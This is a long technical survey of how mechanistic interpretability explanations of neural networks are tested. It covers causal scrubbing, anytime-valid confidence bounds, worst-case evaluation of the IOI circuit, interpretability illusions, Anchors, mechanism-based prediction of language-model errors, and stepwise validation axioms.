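In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, an explanation of three attention heads preserved 72% of the performance. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, a simple version of the usual explanation preserved only 35%. A version that let information pass along several more routes preserved 86%.

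Redwood Research preferred to replace a component's activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this keeps the component's usual range of values and removes only its connection with the current input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one condition of this stricter test was much harder to satisfy than a test with averages, and that the paper's circuits don't fully pass.

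A false explanation can still score well. It may omit a component that suppresses a rule of thumb, as the Negative Name Mover Heads may do. Scrubbing that component can then improve performance and hide the omission. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months.

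### Bounds that allow for looking early

Most explanations fail some tests, and researchers tend to look at results as they come in. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong when the sample size is fixed in advance. Checking after every hundred tests and stopping when the result looks favourable raises that chance, because each check is another opportunity for the interval to be wrong.

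Amir Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* addresses this for any score *Y* between 0 and 1. The tester declares the input distribution *D* and the intervention distribution *P*, then estimates the average score over both. A simple solution divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, so that the chance of the interval ever being wrong is at most 5%. After 2,000 tests, this gives a margin of 0.070 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 if the tester had planned to compute the interval only once.

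A second method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate average *m*, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against *m*. After *n* tests the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

where the stake λ*ₜ* depends only on earlier results. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore rule out every *m* for which the gambler does reach 20, no matter when the tests stop.

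Suppose every score is 1 and the tester wants to show that the average exceeds 0.90. The gambler can stake at most ½, so each test multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 1.05, and reaching 20 takes about 62 tests. Asiaee's comparison of a network with an exact copy of itself took 64. The 3/*n* rule would need about 30, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests needed here.

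Asiaee applied the method to a network that reads handwritten digits. Four compression methods each kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the remaining units' values between two images, made the matching swap in the original network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. Each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped in the heavy version and a 10% chance in the mild version. These are the results for three of the methods with 256 units.

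| Compression method | Agreement, heavy swaps | Agreement, mild swaps | Tests to certify 0.90, mild swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |

None of the 12 compressed networks could be certified at 0.90 under heavy swaps, but several could under mild swaps, including some with fewer units. The claim that a compressed network "matches the original in 99% of tests" is therefore incomplete without the swap rate. The measure of disagreement also mattered, but only under heavy swaps, where two measures gave 0.674 and 0.578 for the same network.

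For the IOI task, Asiaee ran GPT-2 Small on a corrupted prompt and restored a set of heads to their values on the original prompt. The score is the share of the lost logit difference that returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{restored}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *g* is the logit difference, and values below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. Thirteen heads gave an average recovery of 0.972. The gambling method certified an average above 0.90 after 102 tests and above 0.95 after 357.

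The mean shortfall of 0.028 is still an average, and by Markov's inequality, up to 5.6% of prompts could recover half the difference or less. Three Name Mover Heads alone scored 0.964, unsurprisingly, because their restored outputs already contain the results of all the earlier steps. High recovery therefore shows that these heads transmit the answer, but it is little evidence about how the network computes it.

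### Tests aimed at suspected failures

A tester who suspects that certain interventions cause failures will want to try them more often, but a plain average of the results would then overstate the failure rate. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by how likely the intervention was under *P*, divided by how likely it was under the rule the tester used.

Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1% of *P* and always fails, while all others succeed. The tester draws from *P* 70% of the time and picks the suspect kind the other 30%. The suspect kind then makes up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the tests, and each of its failures has a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033. The weighted failure rate is 30.7% × 0.033, or about 1%, which matches the failure rate on *P*. Because 70% of the draws come from *P*, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

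The correction makes the estimate valid, but it may not reduce the number of tests needed. In one comparison, ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that a compressed network with a fidelity of about 0.55 was below 0.70, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. To show that a network with a fidelity of about 0.92 was above 0.90, the medians were 1,217 and 3,800. Targeting failures should help most when they are rare, so it had little chance to help in the first task, where they were common. The sampler also targets failures only through its choice of interventions, and still draws inputs at random from *D*.

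A tester who tries many circuits and reports the best one must also correct for the number tried. With 100 candidates, the simplest correction is to allow each an error probability of 0.05%, which keeps the total at 5%. Asiaee points out that no such correction can show that the chosen score measures what matters about the mechanism.

### The worst of a million pairs

Two years before Asiaee's paper, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the worst cases as well as the average in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested three published circuits: the IOI circuit, one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and one that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from a second, corrupted prompt.

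Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's and the circuit's probabilities for the next word:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w} p_{\text{model}}(w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{model}}(w)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the model and the circuit agree exactly. If the model is nearly certain of one word, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

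To put an upper bound on a high percentile of the divergence, one can sort *n* independent results and take one slightly above that percentile. For example, the result at the 99.5% mark of the sample is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. The bound is wrong only if at least 99.5% of the sample falls below the true 99th percentile, when the expected share is 99%. By a binomial calculation, the chance of that is below 5% with 1,049 samples. The largest result can also serve as a bound. No result in the sample exceeded it, so by the 3/*n* rule at most about 3/*n* of all cases do.

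In the main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. They suggest counting these as only 1,000 samples when applying the bound, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent. They also drew a million independent pairs under the stricter rules of the original studies.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
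|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python documentation | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Later year | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The original rule for IOI required both prompts to mention the same place and object, so only the names differed. Free pairing dropped that requirement. In the worst free pair, Sean gives Tiffany a basketball at a house, while the corrupted prompt is about a drink in a garden. The model's top answer is "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answers are "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt.

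uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing because Wang and colleagues' explanation gives no role to the place or the object. If the explanation is complete, replacing that information shouldn't matter. This is a fair test of that stronger claim, but it is a different test from the one the circuit had originally passed. It also makes individual failures harder to interpret. The same corrupted prompt appears in five of the ten worst IOI pairs, so the replacement may be as much to blame as the input.

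The original pairing avoids this problem and still exposes rare failures. The maximum of 8.83 is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the ten worst pairs listed for this test, the circuit's top answer is always the repeated name, which the mechanism is supposed to suppress. The later-year circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst free pairs.

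Many of the IOI sentences on which the circuit performed worst involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that some components outside the circuit become active only around romantic objects. When they grouped their results by object, the circuit did especially badly on those two, but it also did poorly on some others. The data contained only eight objects, and the pattern first appeared in the worst cases, so new sentences with other objects would be a better test.

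In 2026 Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that objects affect the answer through heads outside the circuit. They studied 137 of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced only after they restored some omitted heads. They then changed what those heads read at the object's position, as if the object had been "snack", and kept the rest of the prompt the same. This corrected 107 of the errors. When they held the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the effect passes through heads that were already in the circuit. They couldn't tell which property of the objects was responsible, so it's still a guess that romance explains the errors.

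In other follow-up work, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits, including tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour and whether it contains unnecessary parts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, and reports a median IOI divergence of 0.048 on held-out prompts. That circuit explains the retrained model, not the original GPT-2 Small, and a median over training runs doesn't limit the divergence on the worst input.

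### Two verdicts on one circuit

The IOI circuit has an average recovery of 0.972, which suggests it is almost complete, but an average divergence of 5.15, which suggests it is broken. Both numbers can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

The tests differ partly in how they obtain the outputs of the circuit's heads. Asiaee copied these outputs from a normal run of the whole network. In the test by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, the heads computed their outputs while everything outside the circuit supplied values from another prompt. A head that depends on something outside the circuit can therefore do well in the first test and badly in the second.

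Recovery concerns only the two names, so it can be perfect even if the circuit's top prediction is "them", while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers prefer KL divergence for this reason, while others prefer accuracy because KL can give too much weight to irrelevant words. *Circuit Condensation* points out that ablation can remove distracting signals from outside the circuit and push the logit difference above the full model's. A recovery score capped at 1 hides this mismatch.

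Changing only which corrupted prompt is paired with each original prompt reduced the mean IOI divergence from 5.15 to 0.59. With the original pairing, components outside the circuit still supply the right place and object, which may help the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats performance under this general kind of replacement as an upper bound on what a circuit could do alone.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the ablation by testing Wang and colleagues' 26 heads on the same prompts with three kinds of replacement. Here faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, measured from an empty-circuit baseline.

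| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over three-name sentences | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Values from one three-name sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model's output | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

The rise to 40.6% does not necessarily mean that single sentences reveal more of the mechanism. With only two possible names, a noisier circuit will pick the wrong one more often, whether or not the model does. The circuit's agreement with the model on right answers also fell.

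The evidence supports the claim that these heads carry most of the model's preference between the two names on the original templates, but not that they reproduce all the model's next-word probabilities or its choices when it makes a mistake.

### States the network never reaches

All these tests combine activations in ways that may never occur in an ordinary run, so a swap could produce the predicted answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

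Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 on every normal run, and the third produces the output. Suppose an experimenter swaps only the component of the activations along the diagonal between the first two units from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the *x* = 5 run even though the third unit did not change, because the swap used the difference in the first unit to activate the second.

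Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. On IOI sentences, they used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the layer 8 perceptron that seemed to encode which name came first. Swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, even though swapping all the perceptron's activations increased it by 8%. The perceptron has 3,072 activations but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space can't affect the output. When they removed the part of the direction in that space, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Swapping along it flipped 74.8% of the answers, and still flipped 63.1% after they removed the part that has no effect on later components.

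In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the check also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, swapping the third unit alone is obviously the faithful intervention. The output depends on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so a change in that unit can be split into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out. Removing the part that cancels leaves only 20% of the effect, so swapping 5 into a run with *x* = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, the faithful direction would also count as an illusion.

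In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping along the perceptron direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The percentage reduction in logit difference can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a real contribution may be too small to change the answer by itself. In a separate experiment on factual recall, they had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

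The two groups agree on much of the underlying geometry. Wu and colleagues expect such directions to be common, but consider them facts about how networks represent information rather than illusions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the division into active and dormant units in the toy network is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. They argue that this can't easily happen in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

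A swap can be faithful even if it produces activations outside the usual range. In the toy network, the faithful swap produces (1, 0, 5), whereas the first and third units are equal in every ordinary run. This does no harm because the first unit has no effect. The other swap changes the second unit, which the output depends on, from 0 to 2.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between harmless and harmful departures. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply. The paper shows how easily departures arise. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Unless the natural region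 is a box aligned with the coordinates, at least one such swap produces a point outside it. The paper also measures departures from the natural distribution for three common kinds of intervention.

Whether it matters that an intervention produces activations unlike those from natural inputs depends on the claim. In one constructed example, an intervention changes a network's decision by activating a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs of the intended class. This shows that the intervention can control the decision, but it is poor evidence for how the network normally makes it. In another example, the same kind of change has no visible effect in one context but changes the answer in a second, so a test run only in the first context would miss the effect.

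Grant and colleagues reduced departures from natural activations by adding a penalty when they fitted the map for a swap. The penalty grows as the altered activations move away from the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a Llama-based language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In an artificial task, maps with smaller departures also tended to work better on new classes. But a smaller departure can still activate a hidden route, and Grant and colleagues have no general test for which departures are harmful.

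This affects failed swaps as well as successful ones. When a circuit gives a strange answer after receiving information about both a basketball in a house and a drink in a garden, the explanation may be incomplete, or the mixture may have pushed the network into a state it never reaches on unaltered prompts. Finding an unaltered prompt on which the model's behavior contradicts the explanation, such as the passages that repeat both names, rules out the second possibility.

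### When a search finds nothing

A counterexample found by searching disproves the claim that an explanation never fails, but not the claim that it fails on at most 1% of inputs, because the counterexample may be one of the permitted failures. To estimate how common such failures are, the tester has to sample inputs at random or reweight the search results to match the stated distribution.

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. If it consisted of independent random draws, the 3/*n* bound applies. For the IOI circuit with its original pairing, the largest divergence in a million independent pairs was 8.83, so no more than about 3 pairs in a million should exceed it. Despite the word "adversarial" in their paper's title, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found their worst cases by sampling and sorting. Adjusting prompts to increase the divergence might have found worse ones.

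A directed search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate, because it doesn't try inputs in proportion to their probability. It shows only that this method found none with this amount of effort. Another method may do better. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose heads to remove one by one and exposed a gap that random removals had missed.

One way to judge a search is to plant failures in copies of the network and count how many it finds. If the search misses most of them, finding no failures in the real network is little evidence that there are none. The evidence is stronger when the search finds nearly all the planted failures, but only for failures that are about as easy to find.

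A search for failures can vary the explanation as well as the inputs. A search over inputs alone may find nothing because the explanation is too vague to contradict. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the test result most. For example, if an explanation leaves out the Negative Name Mover Heads, the adversary could add them, and a large change in the result would reveal the omission.

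Even a thorough search that finds no failures doesn't prove a worst-case claim, because a better method or a longer search may find an input it missed.

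## Mechanisms compared with patterns in observed behaviour

Finding and testing a mechanism takes a lot of work. Someone can also state a condition on a network's inputs and a failure rate without looking inside it, by recording its behaviour and looking for regularities. For prediction, a mechanism is worth the extra work only if it lets us predict something that those regularities don't.

### A rule that fixes the output

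In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain a single prediction with an if-then rule, called an anchor, whose condition states which inputs it covers. In one of their examples, a classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor is that if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the classifier almost always labels it positive, whatever the other words are.

Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the input, and *A* a rule that *x* satisfies. *A* is an anchor if

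$$\Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \;\ge\; \tau$$

The probability on the left is the rule's precision. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, which allows a failure rate ε of 5%. *D* is a distribution over altered versions of *x*. For text, the alterations replace words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. Under *D*(· | *A*), the words in the rule stay unchanged. A rule's coverage is the probability that it applies to a draw from *D*.

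The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it runs the classifier on enough samples to identify the ten most precise candidates, which it keeps. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach 95% precision with high confidence.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict how a system would answer questions about an image, or to say "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, the students were right on 93.0% of the questions they attempted, compared with 57.5% after one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that gives each word a weight. But they attempted only 31.9% of the questions with the anchor, compared with 71.5% with LIME, so much of the anchor's benefit came from showing them when not to guess.

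Anchors can also expose odd behaviour. For a photograph of a dog, the word "What" was enough to make the system answer "dog", even to "What floor is featured in this picture?" However, an anchor for an input near a decision boundary may apply to few other inputs. The anchor for one income prediction needed nine conditions, in a dataset that recorded twelve attributes.

An anchor does not show how the classifier gets its answer. One network might reverse the meaning of "bad" after any "not", while another might have memorised "not bad" as a phrase. Both would have the same anchor, because the altered sentences keep the two words next to each other. They could disagree about "The food was bad and the staff did not care", which satisfies the rule as a reader would apply it but could never appear in the test. By the reweighting bound, the permitted failure rate is also high enough that the guarantee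 disappears once a shift makes some inputs 20 times as likely.

### Predicting errors on changed prompts

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, gave mechanism-based and pattern-based predictors the same job. Each had to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a prompt correctly, first on familiar prompts and then on changed ones. There were five tasks:

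- IOI: give the name that is not repeated.
- PriceTag: say whether a price lies between two limits.
- RAVEL: name the country a city is in.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP: follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

For each task, earlier research had proposed at least part of a mechanism. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the mechanism's key variable. In IOI, this variable is whether the correct name comes first or second.

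Their main predictor, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's value from the new prompt into *k* prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the copied value is "second" and one of those prompts lists Ann before Joe, the model should now answer "Joe". The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted result:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{\text{output after swap } i = \text{predicted output}\}$$

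A low score suggests that the model did not compute a usable value for the variable, so it probably produced its answer another way, and that answer is more likely to be wrong.

The other method, value probing, does not use the swaps. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the activations that store it. If the classifier assigns similar probabilities to "first" and "second" on a new prompt, the method predicts an error.

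The pattern-based predictors used for comparison included the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer, and a linear probe, which is a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last word of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Confidence was computed in several ways, and the scores are for the best one in each case.

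| Familiar prompts | Confidence | Last-word probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| PriceTag | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| RAVEL | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.603 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |

On familiar prompts, a pattern-based method did best in three of the five tasks. The changed prompts kept the task the same but made the model less accurate. These results cover seven of the ten changes.

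| Changed prompts | Confidence | Last-word probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| PriceTag, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| RAVEL, Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| RAVEL, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
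| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The PriceTag probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when only the currency symbol changed, so the probe had probably learned something specific to the original prompts.

The size of the change also matters. In one version of RAVEL, the prompt begins with two example cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted errors about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931 but confidence scored only 0.739.

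### How much of the gain comes from the mechanism

Counterfactual simulation differs from the last-word probe in which activations it uses and what it does with them. To separate the effects of these differences, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the activations that store the key variable. On IOI prompts with Chinese names, this raised the probe's score from 0.607 to 0.806. The choice of activations therefore accounts for part of the gain, and swapping them presumably accounts for most of the rest. In MMLU and UnlearnHP, the best location for the variable was the last word itself, so the two probes were nearly identical and the comparison cannot separate the two effects on those tasks.

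A predictor that uses the mechanism isn't necessarily good. Value probing relies on the same variable as counterfactual simulation, but was often a worse predictor than confidence. Some early-layer variables also passed interchange tests but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

The largest gains were not always in the tasks where a predictor would be most useful. For IOI and PriceTag, a few lines of code can find the right answer, so nobody needs to predict whether the model got it right. For MMLU, the known mechanism covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the law or algebra behind the question. The gain over confidence there was 0.04 with the misleading option, and confidence did better on familiar prompts.

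The results on changed prompts help to answer Makelov and colleagues' objection that distributed alignment search can find a direction that affects the model's output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Such a direction would be less likely to predict the model's mistakes on prompts unlike those used to find it.

Two later papers also use internal mechanisms to predict performance. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the stability of a model's circuits can predict some aspects of how it generalises. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in vision transformers to derive measures for choosing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. These measures do not require labelled images.

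### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

Patterns inside a network can also predict its behaviour on new inputs even when they are not part of the mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every unacceptable string failed both tests. A model could therefore classify all the training strings correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting. Its answer on a string such as "())(" shows which rule it learned, because the numbers are equal but the third bracket closes nothing.

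Some models had attention heads that distinguished positions by whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. The researchers looked for these heads using only familiar strings. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

To test whether the heads caused this, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less well on new strings, as expected. Models with the other type followed it better, so those heads had been hindering the rule-following that their presence predicted. That type was also much more common on familiar strings. The paper suggests that these heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on new strings.

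The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). If the researchers had tested only on familiar strings, they would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered.

Some one-layer models judged the new strings by the first bracket alone. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers. The researchers suspect that a circuit from early in training survived and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs, but they didn't isolate such a circuit. If it exists, it would be a trained counterpart of the dormant branch described earlier.

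These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, who predicted which of one model's answers would be wrong. The bracket study instead predicted which of several known rules each model in a large population would follow. It found a similar link in 79 models that turn statements into questions, though ablating the predictive heads left behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model to establish such a link, and the rules the model might follow on new inputs are not known in advance.

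### Neurons that seem to change their meaning

Many earlier attempts to interpret networks relied on patterns in activations. A common method was to collect the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and look for what they had in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and showed that the pattern found can depend on which collection of texts the inputs come from.

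Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that began with a date and were about historical events. In novels, it responded most strongly to descriptions of someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. The top examples from each source suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, unrelated to the other two.

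The researchers examined 25 neurons across four collections and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, compared with 14% of random lists. But they also saw one in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions in the activations. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role.

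Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences from one collection that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, but those from another collection share a different topic. Not every pattern was an illusion, since some directions tracked a word's frequency in more than one collection. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

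Researchers have since turned from single neurons to features found by sparse autoencoders, but these also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, which limits the autoencoders' use as stand-ins for the full model. They also argue that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single point in training, so a circuit found in GPT-2 Small may not exist in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy of GPT-2 Small trained from another starting point.

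### Simplified models on new structures

Another way to interpret a network is to simplify its activations and study what remains. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such simplifications still match the network on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on properly nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep, and measured how well the models predicted closing brackets.

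One simplification kept only the main directions of variation in the activations that determine where the second layer attends. The researchers found these directions from 1,000 training sequences. On new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, four dimensions were enough to match the full model's predictions almost exactly. On unfamiliar arrangements, the full model was still almost always right, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. This method treats a direction as unimportant if the activations hardly vary along it in the training data, even if the network needs that direction for other structures.

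A different simplification made the second layer attend only to the position with the largest weight. Building it required no sample of data. It matched the network well on unfamiliar arrangements, but did slightly better than the network on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Someone relying on it would instead have overestimated how well the network copes with deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were wider for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, and narrower where many local clues suggest the same answer. A pattern may therefore carry over well in ordinary text but fail on the more algorithmic parts of a task.

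### The same outputs by a different route

A replacement can match a network perfectly on *D* and still work differently. Suppose that part of a network takes two values, *a* and *b*, and computes

$$y = \max(0, a) + \max(0, b)$$

Suppose also that in the data *a* and *b* are always both 1 or both 0. A researcher trains a replacement for this part and, to make it easier to interpret, rewards it for using few active units. It learns

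$$y' = 2\max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

Both formulas give 2 when *a* and *b* are both 1, and 0 when both are 0. The replacement uses one active unit where the original uses two, so it receives a higher reward. Its single unit looks like a detector for the combination of *a* and *b*, but the original processes the two values separately and has no such detector.

No input drawn from *D* can reveal the difference between the original and the replacement, but setting *b* to 0 while *a* stays at 1 does, because the original then gives 1 and the replacement gives 0. A change as small as lowering *a* from 1 to 0.9 also reveals it, because the original's output falls by 0.1 and the replacement's by 0.2. Although the replacement predicts every output on *D* correctly, it is a wrong explanation of how the network produces them.

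### Checking every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four conditions, called axioms, that compare an explanation with the network at every step as well as at the end. The paper divides the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. A map α*ᵢ* translates the network's activations after step *i* into the explanation's symbols, and a map γ*ᵢ* translates symbols back into activations.

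| Axiom | What the tester runs | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation from the start through step *i* | The network's state after step *i*, translated into symbols |
| Component equivalence | Only step *i* of the explanation, starting from the network's own translated state | The network's state after step *i*, translated into symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | The explanation through step *i*, then the rest of the network | The network's final output |
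| Component replaceability | The network with only step *i* replaced | The network's final output |

Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from *D*. The prefix equivalence axiom, for example, is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\alpha_i(\text{network}_{1 \ldots i}(x)) = \text{explanation}_{1 \ldots i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon$$

Checking steps one at a time is not enough, because their errors can add up. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, some step fails for every input, and the full explanation might be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues also point out that interchange intervention accuracy does not directly compare intermediate states.

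They applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula joins ten clauses, such as "(A or B)" and "(B or not C)", and has up to five variables. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. It has two blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a perceptron.

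Attention patterns alone suggested that the first block collects each clause at the position of its second symbol, which attends mainly to itself and the symbol before it. The axioms supported this reading. The translated activations gave the right list of clauses for every test formula, apart from the order of the two symbols within each clause. Replacing the block with a description of it changed the final answer for at most 4.2% of formulas.

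In the second block, the attention patterns show that the model reads the collected clauses, but not how it determines whether they can all be satisfied. The attention heads lower the score for "satisfiable" by about the same amount on every formula, so the decision must come from the perceptron. Only 34 of its 512 neurons matter, and each raises that score. The five variables can be set in 32 ways, and each of these neurons responds to formulas that particular settings make true. The model therefore tests settings and answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

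The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron is active if any setting on its list makes the formula true. The other description uses decision trees, which allow some settings to reduce a neuron's activity. The reported failure rates are upper confidence limits.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |
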